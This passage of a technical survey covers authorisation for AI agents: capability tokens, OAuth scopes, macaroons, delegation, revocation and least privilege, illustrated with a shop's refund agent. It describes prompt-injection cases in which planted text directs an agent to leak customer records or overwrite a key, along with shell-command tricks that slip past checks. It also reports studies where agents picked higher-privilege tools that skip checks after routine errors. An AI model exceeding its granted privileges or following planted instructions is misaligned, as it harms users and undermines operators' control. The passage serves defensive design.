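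Somebody first has to write a policy with a grant for each capability. Their example for bank transfers gives each token a lifetime of 30 seconds and a budget of one call. A similar grant for refunds would work as follows in Dana's shop. At 10:00:00 the agent proposes issue_refund for ticket 418 and 30 euros, and declares its intent as "refund_ticket". The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

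1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which would mean withdrawing all its capabilities after suspicious behaviour.
2. The catalogue of capabilities includes the requested one.
3. Arguments that the policy protects, such as a payee, do not come solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the required level.
6. The agent already holds a valid token, in the same session, for every capability that this one depends on.
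7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with capabilities the agent already holds in the session.

The intent check is weaker than it looks because the model supplies the intent. An agent under an outsider's influence can still declare "refund_ticket". Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that the declaration only ties the token to one purpose in the policy, so the agent can't use it for another.

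The trust score starts at 0.8. A normal outcome raises a score *t* to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and an anomaly cuts it to 0.7*t*. From the starting score, three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write permission after the second anomaly and all permissions after the third.

These defaults could penalize honest agents, because every refusal by the policy engine counts as an anomaly. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, so after one refusal an agent could not make payments until it had 79 normal outcomes. Malik and colleagues regularly saw such refusals without any attack. An outsider could also disable the shop's agent by planting text that provokes three refusals. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that the legitimate request in each trial always went through in all 23 settings they tried, but one request per trial is a weak test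 for an agent that makes hundreds.

If all seven conditions hold, the agent gets a token with 13 fields. For Dana's refund, they might read:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | t-7301 |
| Agent | support-agent |
| Action | write |
| Resource | payments/refunds |
| Declared intent | refund_ticket |
| Session | dana-22 |
| Trust score at issue | 0.80 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
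| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | read_customer |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | financial_write |
| Audit record | a-5512 |

The policy engine signs these fields with a private key and packs them into a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data. The gateway can use the matching public key to confirm that the engine made the token and that nobody has altered it, without contacting the engine. The last field points to the log entry for the decision. AgentCap writes that entry in the same step as the decision, so no token goes unrecorded because someone forgot to add a logging command.

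The agent presents the token with its call. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time, revocation status and remaining budget, the identity of the presenting agent, and whether the call matches the token's action and resource. The signature covers only what was fixed at issue, so the gateway must keep its own record of spent budgets and revoked tokens. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the call and the payment service refunds 30 euros. A second call fails because the budget is spent, and the token expires at 10:00:30 in any case.

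However, the budget applies to each token separately, and none of the seven conditions depends on earlier tokens. An agent stuck in a loop could request a new token for the same refund and pay it again, so the shop still needs a limit for the whole task or an idempotency key like the one ScopeGate can require.

The token also omits the ticket number and the amount. AgentCap checks protected arguments when it issues the token, and its gateway later compares only the action and the resource. This is reasonable as long as a trusted wrapper handles both steps for the same call. If the token were sent to an outside payment company, that company couldn't tell from it that Dana meant 30 euros.

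Issuing and verifying a token takes about 0.15 milliseconds in total. Over 10,000 runs, the median was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one. A chain with three levels of delegation took 151.4 microseconds. These times exclude any network trips between the components, but the cryptography is fast enough to use a new token for each call.

### When a capability covers a call

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) include the arguments in their definition of a capability. They built CapScope, a system for coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

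In CapScope, a capability is a pair Cap[*e*, *φ*]. The first part, *e*, is an effect type, such as read or write. The second, *φ*, is a predicate, meaning a test that is either true or false for given arguments. Write *eff*(*t*) for the type of effect that tool *t* has. A capability covers a call to *t* with arguments *a* when both parts match:

Cap[*e*, *φ*] covers (*t*, *a*) ⇔ *eff*(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(*a*) is true

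CapScope runs a call only if the agent holds a capability that covers it. Its three effect types are read, write and execute. A shop could add a fourth for refunds and give Dana's agent Cap[refund, *φ*], where *φ*(ticket, amount) is true when ticket = 418 and 0 < amount ≤ 30. This capability would not cover a refund of 45 euros, which fails the predicate, or any email, which has a different effect type.

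Before the agent reads any project files, CapScope sends the developer's request and a list of file names to a language model, which proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal, turns it into capabilities and freezes them. Text that the agent reads later can't widen them, though a developer can approve a single extra capability during the task. Mellafe Zuvic's rule against any model output in the policy would forbid using the model's proposal. Bouras and colleagues accept it because the model sees no file contents. An attacker might still plant instructions in a file name, but they did not test this.

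Instead of using tokens, CapScope keeps a separate store of capabilities for each agent, outside the model's reach, and looks them up when the agent proposes a call. The agent holds no credential, so planted text can't trick it into leaking one. But another company's payment service can't use a store on the developer's computer, so authority that crosses such a boundary still needs a token.

### Why arguments need a standard form

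A predicate can fail if the same file or command can be written in several ways. Suppose an agent may write only inside the folder src. The path src/../.env starts with src, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to .env, a file outside src where developers often keep passwords. A link inside src to another folder has the same effect. CapScope therefore works out a file's real location before applying the predicate.

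Shell commands are harder because one line can contain several. In the examples below, the agent may run pytest, a program that tests code, and write inside src:

| Proposed call | Begins with permitted text | CapScope's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Write to src/parser.py | yes | allowed |
| Write to src/../.env | yes | blocked |
| Run `pytest tests/` | yes | allowed |
| Run `pytest && curl ...` | yes | blocked |
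| Run `pytest $(...)` | yes | blocked |

The && in the fourth call starts a second command, which contacts another computer. CapScope splits the line and checks each command separately. In the last call, the shell would run whatever is in the brackets and insert its output, so CapScope rejects the line outright.

CapScope strips redirections, which send a command's output to a file, before it checks a command. The line `pytest > src/auth/keys.py` would therefore pass even for an agent with no write permission, and the test output would overwrite the file. An attacker may also have written some of the project code that pytest runs. Bouras and colleagues leave both problems to a sandbox that limits what a running program can access.

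Business tools have similar problems with data. Coetzee's token carries a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name, its arguments and the target service:

digest = SHA-256(label ‖ standard form of {tool, arguments, target})

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing a digest, or fingerprint, of data, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The service recomputes the digest from the call it receives and refuses the call if the result differs from the original digest. If a call lists the amount twice, first as 30 and then as 3,000, the checking code might keep the first value while the payment code keeps the last. The digest would then match, and the service would pay 3,000 euros. Coetzee therefore requires services to reject repeated names instead of choosing between them. The issuer and the checker must also use the same code to produce the standard form, because any difference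 between two versions could let an attacker bypass the check.

Checks on internet addresses need the same care. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), another individual IETF proposal, lets permission for a domain also cover addresses that end with its name. Cruz intends this for subdomains, but a program that compared only the last letters would let permission for example.org cover badexample.org, which a stranger could register.

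### Scopes, macaroons and signed tokens

The most common format for these limits is the OAuth scope, a short label such as refunds:write that the authorisation server attaches to a token. A label works well for a broad permission, but to include the ticket and the amount, the shop would need a separate label for each combination, such as refunds:418:30, and would soon have as many labels as roles.

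Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, replace the label with structured data. Dana's refund could look like this:

```
{ "type": "refund", "actions": ["issue"],
  "ticket": "418", "max_amount": "30.00", "currency": "EUR" }
```

The extension standardises the container and a few common fields, and each service defines the rest. Two payment companies may therefore describe the same refund differently, and the agent's software has to support both. The service must also check each call against these details, or the token's limits have no effect.

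Macaroons take another approach, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and adds restrictions, called caveats, one at a time. The code from each step serves as the key for the next:

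```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "refund right 7301")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "ticket = 418")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 30")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 10:00:30")
```

The finished macaroon contains the four pieces of text and only the last code, *s*3. To check it, the payment service starts from *K*, repeats the four steps and compares its result with *s*3. It then tests every caveat against the call.

The chain lets anyone who holds the macaroon narrow it without asking the issuer. The agent can add "amount <= 10" by computing HMAC(*s*3, "amount <= 10") and passing on the new code in place of *s*3. The recipient can't remove a caveat, because that requires an earlier code, which the macaroon doesn't contain. Adding "amount <= 500" has no effect, because the limit of 30 still applies. This works only if caveats can only restrict. Coetzee warns against caveat languages that can also express "allow X", since a holder could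 use them to gain authority.

The main drawback of macaroons is that a service needs *K* to check one, and with *K* it could also make new ones. That is fine when the payment service issues its own macaroons, but risky if several companies have to check them. Signed JSON tokens such as AgentCap's avoid this, because the public key that verifies a token can't create one. But to add a restriction to a signed token, the holder has to get a new one or sign a further token that refers to it.

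| Format | How it expresses Dana's limit | What a service needs to check it | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | A label whose meaning the parties agree beforehand | The meaning of the label and a valid token | The authorisation server |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Structured fields | The meaning of the fields and a valid token | The authorisation server |
| Macaroon | A list of caveats | The issuer's secret key | Any holder |
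| Signed JSON token | Any fields the issuer includes | The issuer's public key | The issuer, or a holder who signs a further link |

These formats can also be combined, for example by putting the structured fields of a Rich Authorization Request inside a signed JSON token. Cruz proposes something similar. One of Cruz's example tokens lets an agent search a single web domain up to 50 times an hour and create articles only as drafts. It lasts an hour, while Dana's lasts 30 seconds. Cruz counts requests separately for each token, so an agent that can get a second token gets another 50 searches, much as with AgentCap's budgets.

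### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol's rules affect many more tools than these research designs do. Authorisation is optional in the latest revision, dated 28 July 2026. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) bases it on OAuth 2.1 for tool servers that agents reach over the web, and says that servers on the user's own computer should take credentials from their environment instead.

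If a web server supports authorisation, the agent's software must name that server when it asks for a token, then send the token with every request. The server must check that the token was meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the token on to another service. For example, if Dana's agent connects to a malicious weather server, that server can't use the token it receives to make refunds at the payment service.

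The protocol expresses permissions as OAuth scopes and has no standard field for an amount, a ticket or a recipient. A server may use the arguments of a call to determine which scope the call requires, so the payment service could require a separate scope for refunds above 50 euros. However, it would have to define that scope itself, and other services would not recognize it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also note that the protocol has no standard for the intent of a call or the source of its arguments.

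Tokens become broader as software requests further permissions. If a token lacks a scope, the server replies with the scopes the call needs. The software then requests a new token that covers those scopes and all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. Suppose Dana's agent uses one server for tickets, refunds and email. It starts with permission to read tickets, then adds permission to make refunds, and then to send email. Its third token allows all three. An operator who wants a separate token for each operation needs an extra component, such as AgentCap's wrapper.

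According to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway can decide whether to allow the tool without reading the rest of the message. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only the header can block issue_refund altogether, but it can't allow a refund of 30 euros while blocking one of 3,000.

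More detailed permissions may come later. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol project listed two active working groups, one on scopes for individual tools and one on richer formats, including Rich Authorization Requests. The project has since merged such groups into one, and both subjects are still matters for discussion under the new charter.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, it needs a way to pass on some of its authority without increasing it. Deriving a credential that allows no more than the original is called attenuation. In AgentCap, the sub-agent's token must keep the parent's action *a* and resource *r*. Its call budget *b* and expiry time *e* may not exceed the parent's, and its remaining depth *d*, the number of further times that agents may delegate the right, must be smaller. With a prime for the sub-agent's values,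 the rule is:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

Because the depth falls at each step, no chain can go on forever. Suppose the support agent has a token to email the customer on ticket 418. It asks a drafting agent to write and send the message, and the drafting agent passes the job to a translation agent because the customer writes in Finnish:

| Token | Holder | Signed by | Budget | Expires | Remaining depth |
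|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Support agent | Policy engine | 2 | 10:05:00 | 2 |
| First link | Drafting agent | Support agent | 1 | 10:03:00 | 1 |
| Second link | Translation agent | Drafting agent | 1 | 10:02:00 | 0 |

The translation agent tries to send the email at 10:01:30. The gateway starts with the last link and works back to the root:

1. It verifies the drafting agent's signature on the second link and compares the limits with those of the first: 1 ≤ 1 for the budget, 10:02:00 ≤ 10:03:00 for the expiry and 0 < 1 for the depth. It also checks that nobody has revoked this link.
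2. It does the same for the first link, with the support agent's signature and the limits of the root.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the root token and verifies the policy engine's signature on it.

All three steps succeed, so the email goes out. If the shop had revoked the drafting agent's link at 10:01:00, the call would have failed at step 2, even though the translation agent's own token was valid for another 30 seconds. The gateway repeats the whole check for every call. The translation agent can't pass the job on again, because its remaining depth is zero.

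Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap rejected them all. They wrote both the attacks and the defence, so the result mainly shows that the software enforces its own rules.

Those rules also don't limit the total that several sub-agents receive, because they only compare each sub-agent with its parent. An agent allowed to send two emails could allow each of three sub-agents to send two, and every delegation would pass the check although the total is six. To keep the total at two, the gateway has to count each email against the root token's limit as well. The same can happen with money. In an example by Subramanian and Sengupta, a travel agent with 5,000 dollars for a holiday gives 1,500 to a flight agent, then delegates the hotel and restaurant bookings to others. Each share may be below 5,000 dollars while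 the sum is far above it.

Requiring the same action and resource is simple but coarse. CapScope allows narrower permissions, so an agent that may write anywhere in src can give a sub-agent the right to change only src/parser.py. The new capability must have the same effect type as the original, and its predicate may be true only where the original's is. This also lets CapScope give different rights to agents working on the same task. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, one sub-agent runs a project's tests and another repairs the code. The test results contain a planted instruction to replace a security key in src. The sub-agent running the tests reads the instruction but has no right to write, so CapScope blocks the change.

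A coordinating agent in CapScope can also grant rights it doesn't hold, within the limits frozen at the start, so it can work with read-only access while a sub-agent edits files. But planted text may cause the coordinator to grant a right to the wrong sub-agent. AgentCap prevents that mistake by requiring the coordinator to hold a right before granting it, but the coordinator then has to hold every right its sub-agents need. For Dana's shop, the better choice depends on whether the coordinator reads customers' messages. If it does, it should hold as few rights as possible and be able to grant only a few.

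Coetzee's proposal keeps a limit in force even when a later token in the chain omits it. Suppose the root token allows refunds of up to 50 euros and the next token doesn't mention an amount. A service that read only the second token might assume there was no limit. The proposal requires the service to allow only what every token in the chain permits, so the limit remains 50 euros. Each token also contains a fingerprint of its parent, which stops an attacker from attaching a genuine token to a different, more powerful parent.

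### Revocation and offline checks

A service that can verify a token without contacting another service is fast and keeps working when the issuer is down, but it can't detect that the token has been revoked. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard, or even impossible, if every check happens offline. They would usually accept the delay of asking a central service whether a token is still valid.

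They also discuss ways to handle revocation without a central service. Tokens can expire after about five minutes, and revoked ones can be refused renewal. Alternatively, the service checking a token can follow the chain back through every parent, which takes longer as the chain grows. They also suggest a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value that a service can use to check whether a token is still in the valid set, but warn that it is complex to run.

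Coetzee has each service keep a signed list of revoked tokens and update it in the background. The service checks every token in the chain against its local copy and refuses the call if the list is missing or out of date. A revocation therefore takes effect only at the next update. If the list refreshes once a minute, Dana's 30-second refund token could easily expire first, so revocation is much more useful for a root token that lasts a working day. However, a failure to update the list stops every agent that depends on it. Coetzee therefore requires the log to distinguish a failed check from an unavailable list, so that staff don't mistake an outage for an attack.

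### Stolen tokens

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat product from the company Salesloft, to copy data from many businesses' Salesforce accounts. Those businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, so the attackers didn't need to persuade a model or guess a password. According to the Model Context Protocol's security rules, requests with stolen tokens look legitimate to the service that receives them.

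An issuer can guard against the use of stolen tokens by binding each token to a key. The agent's software creates a private key that never leaves its own system, and the issuer puts the matching public key, or its fingerprint, into the token. With every request, the software signs a fresh proof that it has the private key, which a thief who has copied only the token can't do. OAuth has two standard methods for this. DPoP adds a small signed message to each request, and mutual TLS uses the certificates that set up the encrypted connection. Coetzee's proposal makes such a proof compulsory and Cruz's recommends it. The Model Context Protocol requires only bearer tokens in its core text, though it advises issuers to keep them short-lived.

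If a company stores bound tokens and their keys together, an attacker who breaks into that system can steal both and use the tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore keep the keys in a separate program called a wallet. The wallet can prove the agent's identity to a service when the agent asks, but the model never sees a key, so no prompt can make it reveal one. Short token lifetimes also help, provided the attacker can't steal the longer-lasting credential that the software uses to get new tokens.

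Neither measure stops prompt injection. If planted text causes Dana's agent to make a call, the call still comes from the real agent, with the real key and a fresh token.

### Valid tokens and unwanted calls

A valid token shows that the issuer approved a call within certain limits, but the user may not have wanted that call. Coetzee acknowledges that the proposed tokens can't stop an agent from doing something harmful that it is authorized to do, and that they don't protect against an attacker who controls the issuer's signing key.

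The limits in a token are also only as trustworthy as their source. If they come from the agent's request instead of a form that Dana filled in, an outsider may have chosen the amount, and the signature only protects that amount from later changes.

Even well-limited tokens can be abused. The customer on ticket 418 may be lying about a broken lamp, and the token would still permit the refund. Combining permitted calls can also do harm. Bouras and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy secrets between them. Dana's agent has one token to read customer records and another to email the customer on ticket 418. If that customer planted the paragraph, the agent could read the records with the first token and email them to the attacker with the second.

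## Choosing how narrow a scope should be

A token enforces whatever limits its issuer chose, so somebody has to choose them well. Ferraiolo and Kuhn derived least privilege from a person's job, but an agent's needs change from one step to the next. Surapani and colleagues therefore define least privilege for agents at several levels, one of which is the authority passed to sub-agents. The others apply to a single agent, and time adds a further limit. For the refund on ticket 418, they could look like this:

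| Level | Question | Limit for ticket 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools can the agent see? | All of Dana's except delete_customer |
| Step | Does this step need the call? | No email until the refund has gone through |
| Arguments | On what, to whom and how much? | This ticket, this customer, 30 euros |
| Data | How much comes back to the model? | Name and email address, no card details |
| Time | How long does the permission last? | Until the step is finished |

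Hiding delete_customer prevents deletions but doesn't stop the email to the outsider. The argument limit blocks that email. The data limit helps even if every other limit fails, because an agent can't leak card details it never received.

Ordinary OAuth scopes don't restrict the arguments of a call. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), the PAuth paper, points out that the server can't distinguish the transfer a user wanted from any other transfer the scope permits.

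### Deriving a scope from an application's permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail or Slack and works out which OAuth scopes a task needs. It first uses each service's public documentation to list the operations that each scope permits. If one scope permits everything another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader. The result resembles a classical role hierarchy. MiniScope ignores the scopes' names, which can mislead. In Outlook, for example, Mail.Read looks like a part of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't.

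The agent then submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. Write *x*(*v*) = 1 if it selects scope *v*, and 0 if it doesn't:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*), where at least one selected scope must permit each planned call

MiniScope chooses the set of scopes that permits the fewest operations, adding up the count for each scope. Suppose a helpdesk service has a tickets scope with four operations, a customers scope with four, and a cases scope with five, which include reading a ticket and reading a customer record. If an agent needs to do both, taking the narrowest scope for each call would permit a total of eight operations. MiniScope would choose the cases scope, which permits five.

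If the agent lacks a scope it needs, MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse or allow it once, for this session or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls within the granted scopes. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse it. But refusing ends the task, so the agent never sends the reply.

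Developers only have to match their tools to the operations in the documentation, but users have more to do. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A language model wrote the requests and no real people took part, so the simulation can't show how carefully anyone would read the confirmation prompts.

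Leaving the choice of scopes to a model is less reliable. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also found excess permissions in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its features needed 32, and it could modify and delete emails although its interface advertised read-only access.

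MiniScope would not stop the outsider in Dana's shop. Her task requires permission to send email, and that scope covers every recipient. Zhu and colleagues accept this because they expect that people who had to approve every recipient would start approving requests without reading them.

### Writing a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also limits tool arguments. It checks every call against rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted.

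This is enough when the request contains everything the agent needs to know. In Shi and colleagues' main example, however, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Nobody can write complete rules for that task before the agent opens the email:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the rules | How Progent treats it |
|---|---|---|
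| The user's request | Allow a search for that one email | First policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack | Add reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is alice | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Narrowing, automatic |
| A planted email asks for the inbox to go to a stranger | Add sending email, if the planted text fools the model | Expansion, needs approval |

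A solver, which is a program that can prove statements in formal logic, compares the old and new rules. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change that removes one permission and adds another is therefore an expansion.

The to-do list and the planted instruction both arrive as text returned by a tool, and the solver cannot tell which one the user wants. It guarantees only that neither can widen the policy without approval. The operator decides whether a person approves expansions or the software accepts or refuses them automatically. In tests, only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a person would see few prompts, but approving the wrong one would still let the attack through.

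By default, nobody reviews the first policy. If the model interpreted Dana's request too generously, the policy could allow refunds of any amount, and every later comparison would use it as the baseline. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in policies would rule out Progent altogether. A less drastic remedy is to add fixed rules, which Progent enforces ahead of the model's, such as one forbidding refunds above 50 euros in every task at the shop.

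Developers can add Progent to an agent with a few lines of code or by routing the agent's traffic through a separate proxy. Calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy, so it can't check them.

### When no scope is the smallest

MiniScope's solver always returns an answer if the available scopes can cover the plan, but the answer may depend on how the solver scores the scopes. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined how often this problem arises in the permission tables that Microsoft publishes for Graph, the interface to its business services, and that Google publishes for 517 interfaces. Xu grouped related operations into tasks, such as all the operations on one type of Google resource, and used a program to find the permissions that would suffice for each task.

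Write *A*(*F*) for all the operations that a grant *F* allows. One grant is smaller than another if it allows only part of what the other does:

*F* is smaller than *G* ⇔ *A*(*F*) ⊂ *A*(*G*)

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something the others don't. Xu found more than one minimal grant for 3.2 per cent of the Google tasks and for 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of sign-in. The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks, but the figures for the two larger groups were both about 30 per cent.

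Suppose an agent has to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

Both allow the agent to read the project information. The first also lets it change data in BigQuery, which the second doesn't, while the second reaches at least 17 services that the first doesn't. A company worried about damage to its data would choose the read-only scope, and one worried about leaks would choose bigquery. (Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request, which may explain why a read-only scope has 61 of them.)

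By default, MiniScope minimizes the number of operations, so it would choose bigquery. If it minimized the number of operations that change something, it would choose the other scope. Whoever decides what an automatic selector minimizes therefore also decides which risk matters more for every later task. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

A single privilege rating isn't enough to choose the narrowest scope. One Microsoft task has two minimal permissions, which reach 355 and 11 endpoints (the addresses through which software requests operations), but Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level. Models aren't dependable at choosing scopes either. Xu offered six models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, and they chose a minimal one in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 per cent of decisions, another option was no riskier than the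 chosen one on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one.

The tasks came from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents run into the problem. A gateway can avoid part of the problem by allowing only the operations the task needs, even if Google offers no scope that narrow. But the gateway still has to hold one of the two broad tokens, and which one it holds determines what a thief could do with it.

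### Whether agents choose the lesser privilege

Within its scope, an agent may have several ways to do a task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose the least powerful one. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios has three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record a new manager for an employee. The lower-privilege tools check the change, notify people and keep a log, while one of the higher-privilege tools skips the checks and writes directly to the staff database.

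The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a service being down for maintenance. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

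Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. No attacker was involved, so an outage alone can lead an agent to use an administrator's tool. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where such errors are much less common than in these scenarios.

One way to reduce over-privileged choices is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the same scenarios, with labels such as "administer, cost 8/10" added to the tools. In the model that improved most, the rate of over-privileged choices fell by 19.3 percentage points, to half its previous level. Labels giving response times had no such effect, so the improvement came from the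 information about privilege.

On most models, though, the labels mainly made the agent try the other tools once before using the powerful one. Yang and colleagues' measure doesn't count these later choices, although a second call to an ordinary tool would have worked. With both the labels and an instruction to prefer low privileges, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent in the best case. Almost half the scenarios still weren't completed that way, so if a task never needs direct access to the staff database, the operator should leave that tool out of the agent's scope.

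### Permissions that outlast their use

A permission can be necessary at one step and a liability at the next. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by comparing the permissions an agent could use at each step with those it needs. Write *A*(*t*) for the permissions available at step *t* and *N*(*t*) for those needed then. Capability-step exposure adds up the unnecessary ones:

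exposure = Σ |*A*(*t*) \ *N*(*t*)|

Suppose the shop adds a close_ticket tool to Dana's role, so that she has six tools, and her agent handles the refund in five steps. The table counts the unnecessary tools under four arrangements:

| Step and tool needed | Whole role | Task's tools from the start | Added when needed, then kept | Only for the current step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. search_tickets | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
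| 2. read_customer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. issue_refund | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. send_email | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. close_ticket | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total exposure | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Part due to tools no longer needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tools still available afterwards | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Leaving out delete_customer removes 5 units of exposure, and adding tools only when the agent needs them removes another 10. Only revoking permissions reduces the 10 units from tools the agent has finished with. Yu and colleagues call the last row residual privilege debt, the authority that remains after the task ends.

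They found the same pattern in 12 workflows they wrote. Average exposure was 117.33, 26, 13 and 0 units under the four arrangements, and in each of the first three, 13 units came from permissions the agent had finished using. An agent that adds permissions one step at a time, taking the narrowest each time, rarely ends up with more in total than the task requires. Xu compared this approach with planning the whole task in advance and found the same total in about 99 per cent of 23,448 generated Google workflows.

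In a small test, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B read, draft, send and archive an email. After it sent the message, a planted delivery receipt asked it to send another to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three where that permission had expired at the end of the sending step. Every run completed the original task. Because all the runs used the same workflow and planted text, the test shows that expiring permissions can block such an attack, but not how often they would.

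Whether expiry helps also depends on when the attack takes effect. Dana's agent reads the outsider's paragraph at step 1 and could send the records to the outsider at step 4, when it legitimately has send_email. Only a limit on the recipient would stop that. Yu and colleagues' zero exposure also assumes that someone knows exactly what each step needs. AgentCap's single-call tokens come close to granting exactly that, if the policy behind them is right.

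### Scopes that are too narrow

Narrow scopes can also block work that nobody foresaw. Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure wrongful denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, but they find no agreed criteria for doing so.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in one repository. A token limited to those would protect the user's private code, but the assistant couldn't use it for the next job, such as fixing a bug. Asking the user for permission each time is a weak safeguard, because users of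 one company's coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

One proposal gives an agent a small default set of permissions, called the baseline. The agent can temporarily gain more, up to an outer limit set by its owner, by drawing on a budget that refills gradually. When the time or the budget runs out, its permissions return to the baseline. A separate ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions regardless of the budget, such as being able to read text from strangers, access private data, and either send information out or change something.

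With *w* for the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing, the cost per minute is:

cost = *s* · Σ *h* · *w*, with *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session, and *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. Suppose the assistant has read public issues, which strangers can write, and must now repair a public project. One of the three properties in the forbidden combination is present, so *s* = 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public project adds a second property, which raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units for 20 minutes.

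The assistant can avoid most of that by reading first. Six minutes of reading use 9 units. The next six minutes, of reading and writing, use 84 because the repeated request has raised the rate to 14 a minute. The total is 93 units, and the assistant holds write access for six minutes instead of 20.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a planted issue contains instructions for the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant gets access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and the owner then receives one request covering 22 more. The ceiling prevents publication even after the assistant has lost access to the private code, because the session keeps a record of what the assistant has read. Parkinson and colleagues chose the figures for illustration and have not built the system. The experiment with privilege labels tested only one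 part of the idea, showing costs to the agent, which was not enough on its own.

The ceiling would also cause trouble in Dana's shop. A refund involves a ticket written by a stranger, a customer's personal data and an outgoing email, so the agent would exceed it every time it told a customer about a refund. Parkinson and colleagues would allow this if the owner approved an exception each time, or if a trusted component passed cleaned data to a separate session. For routine refunds, a trusted program, rather than the agent, could send a fixed notice.

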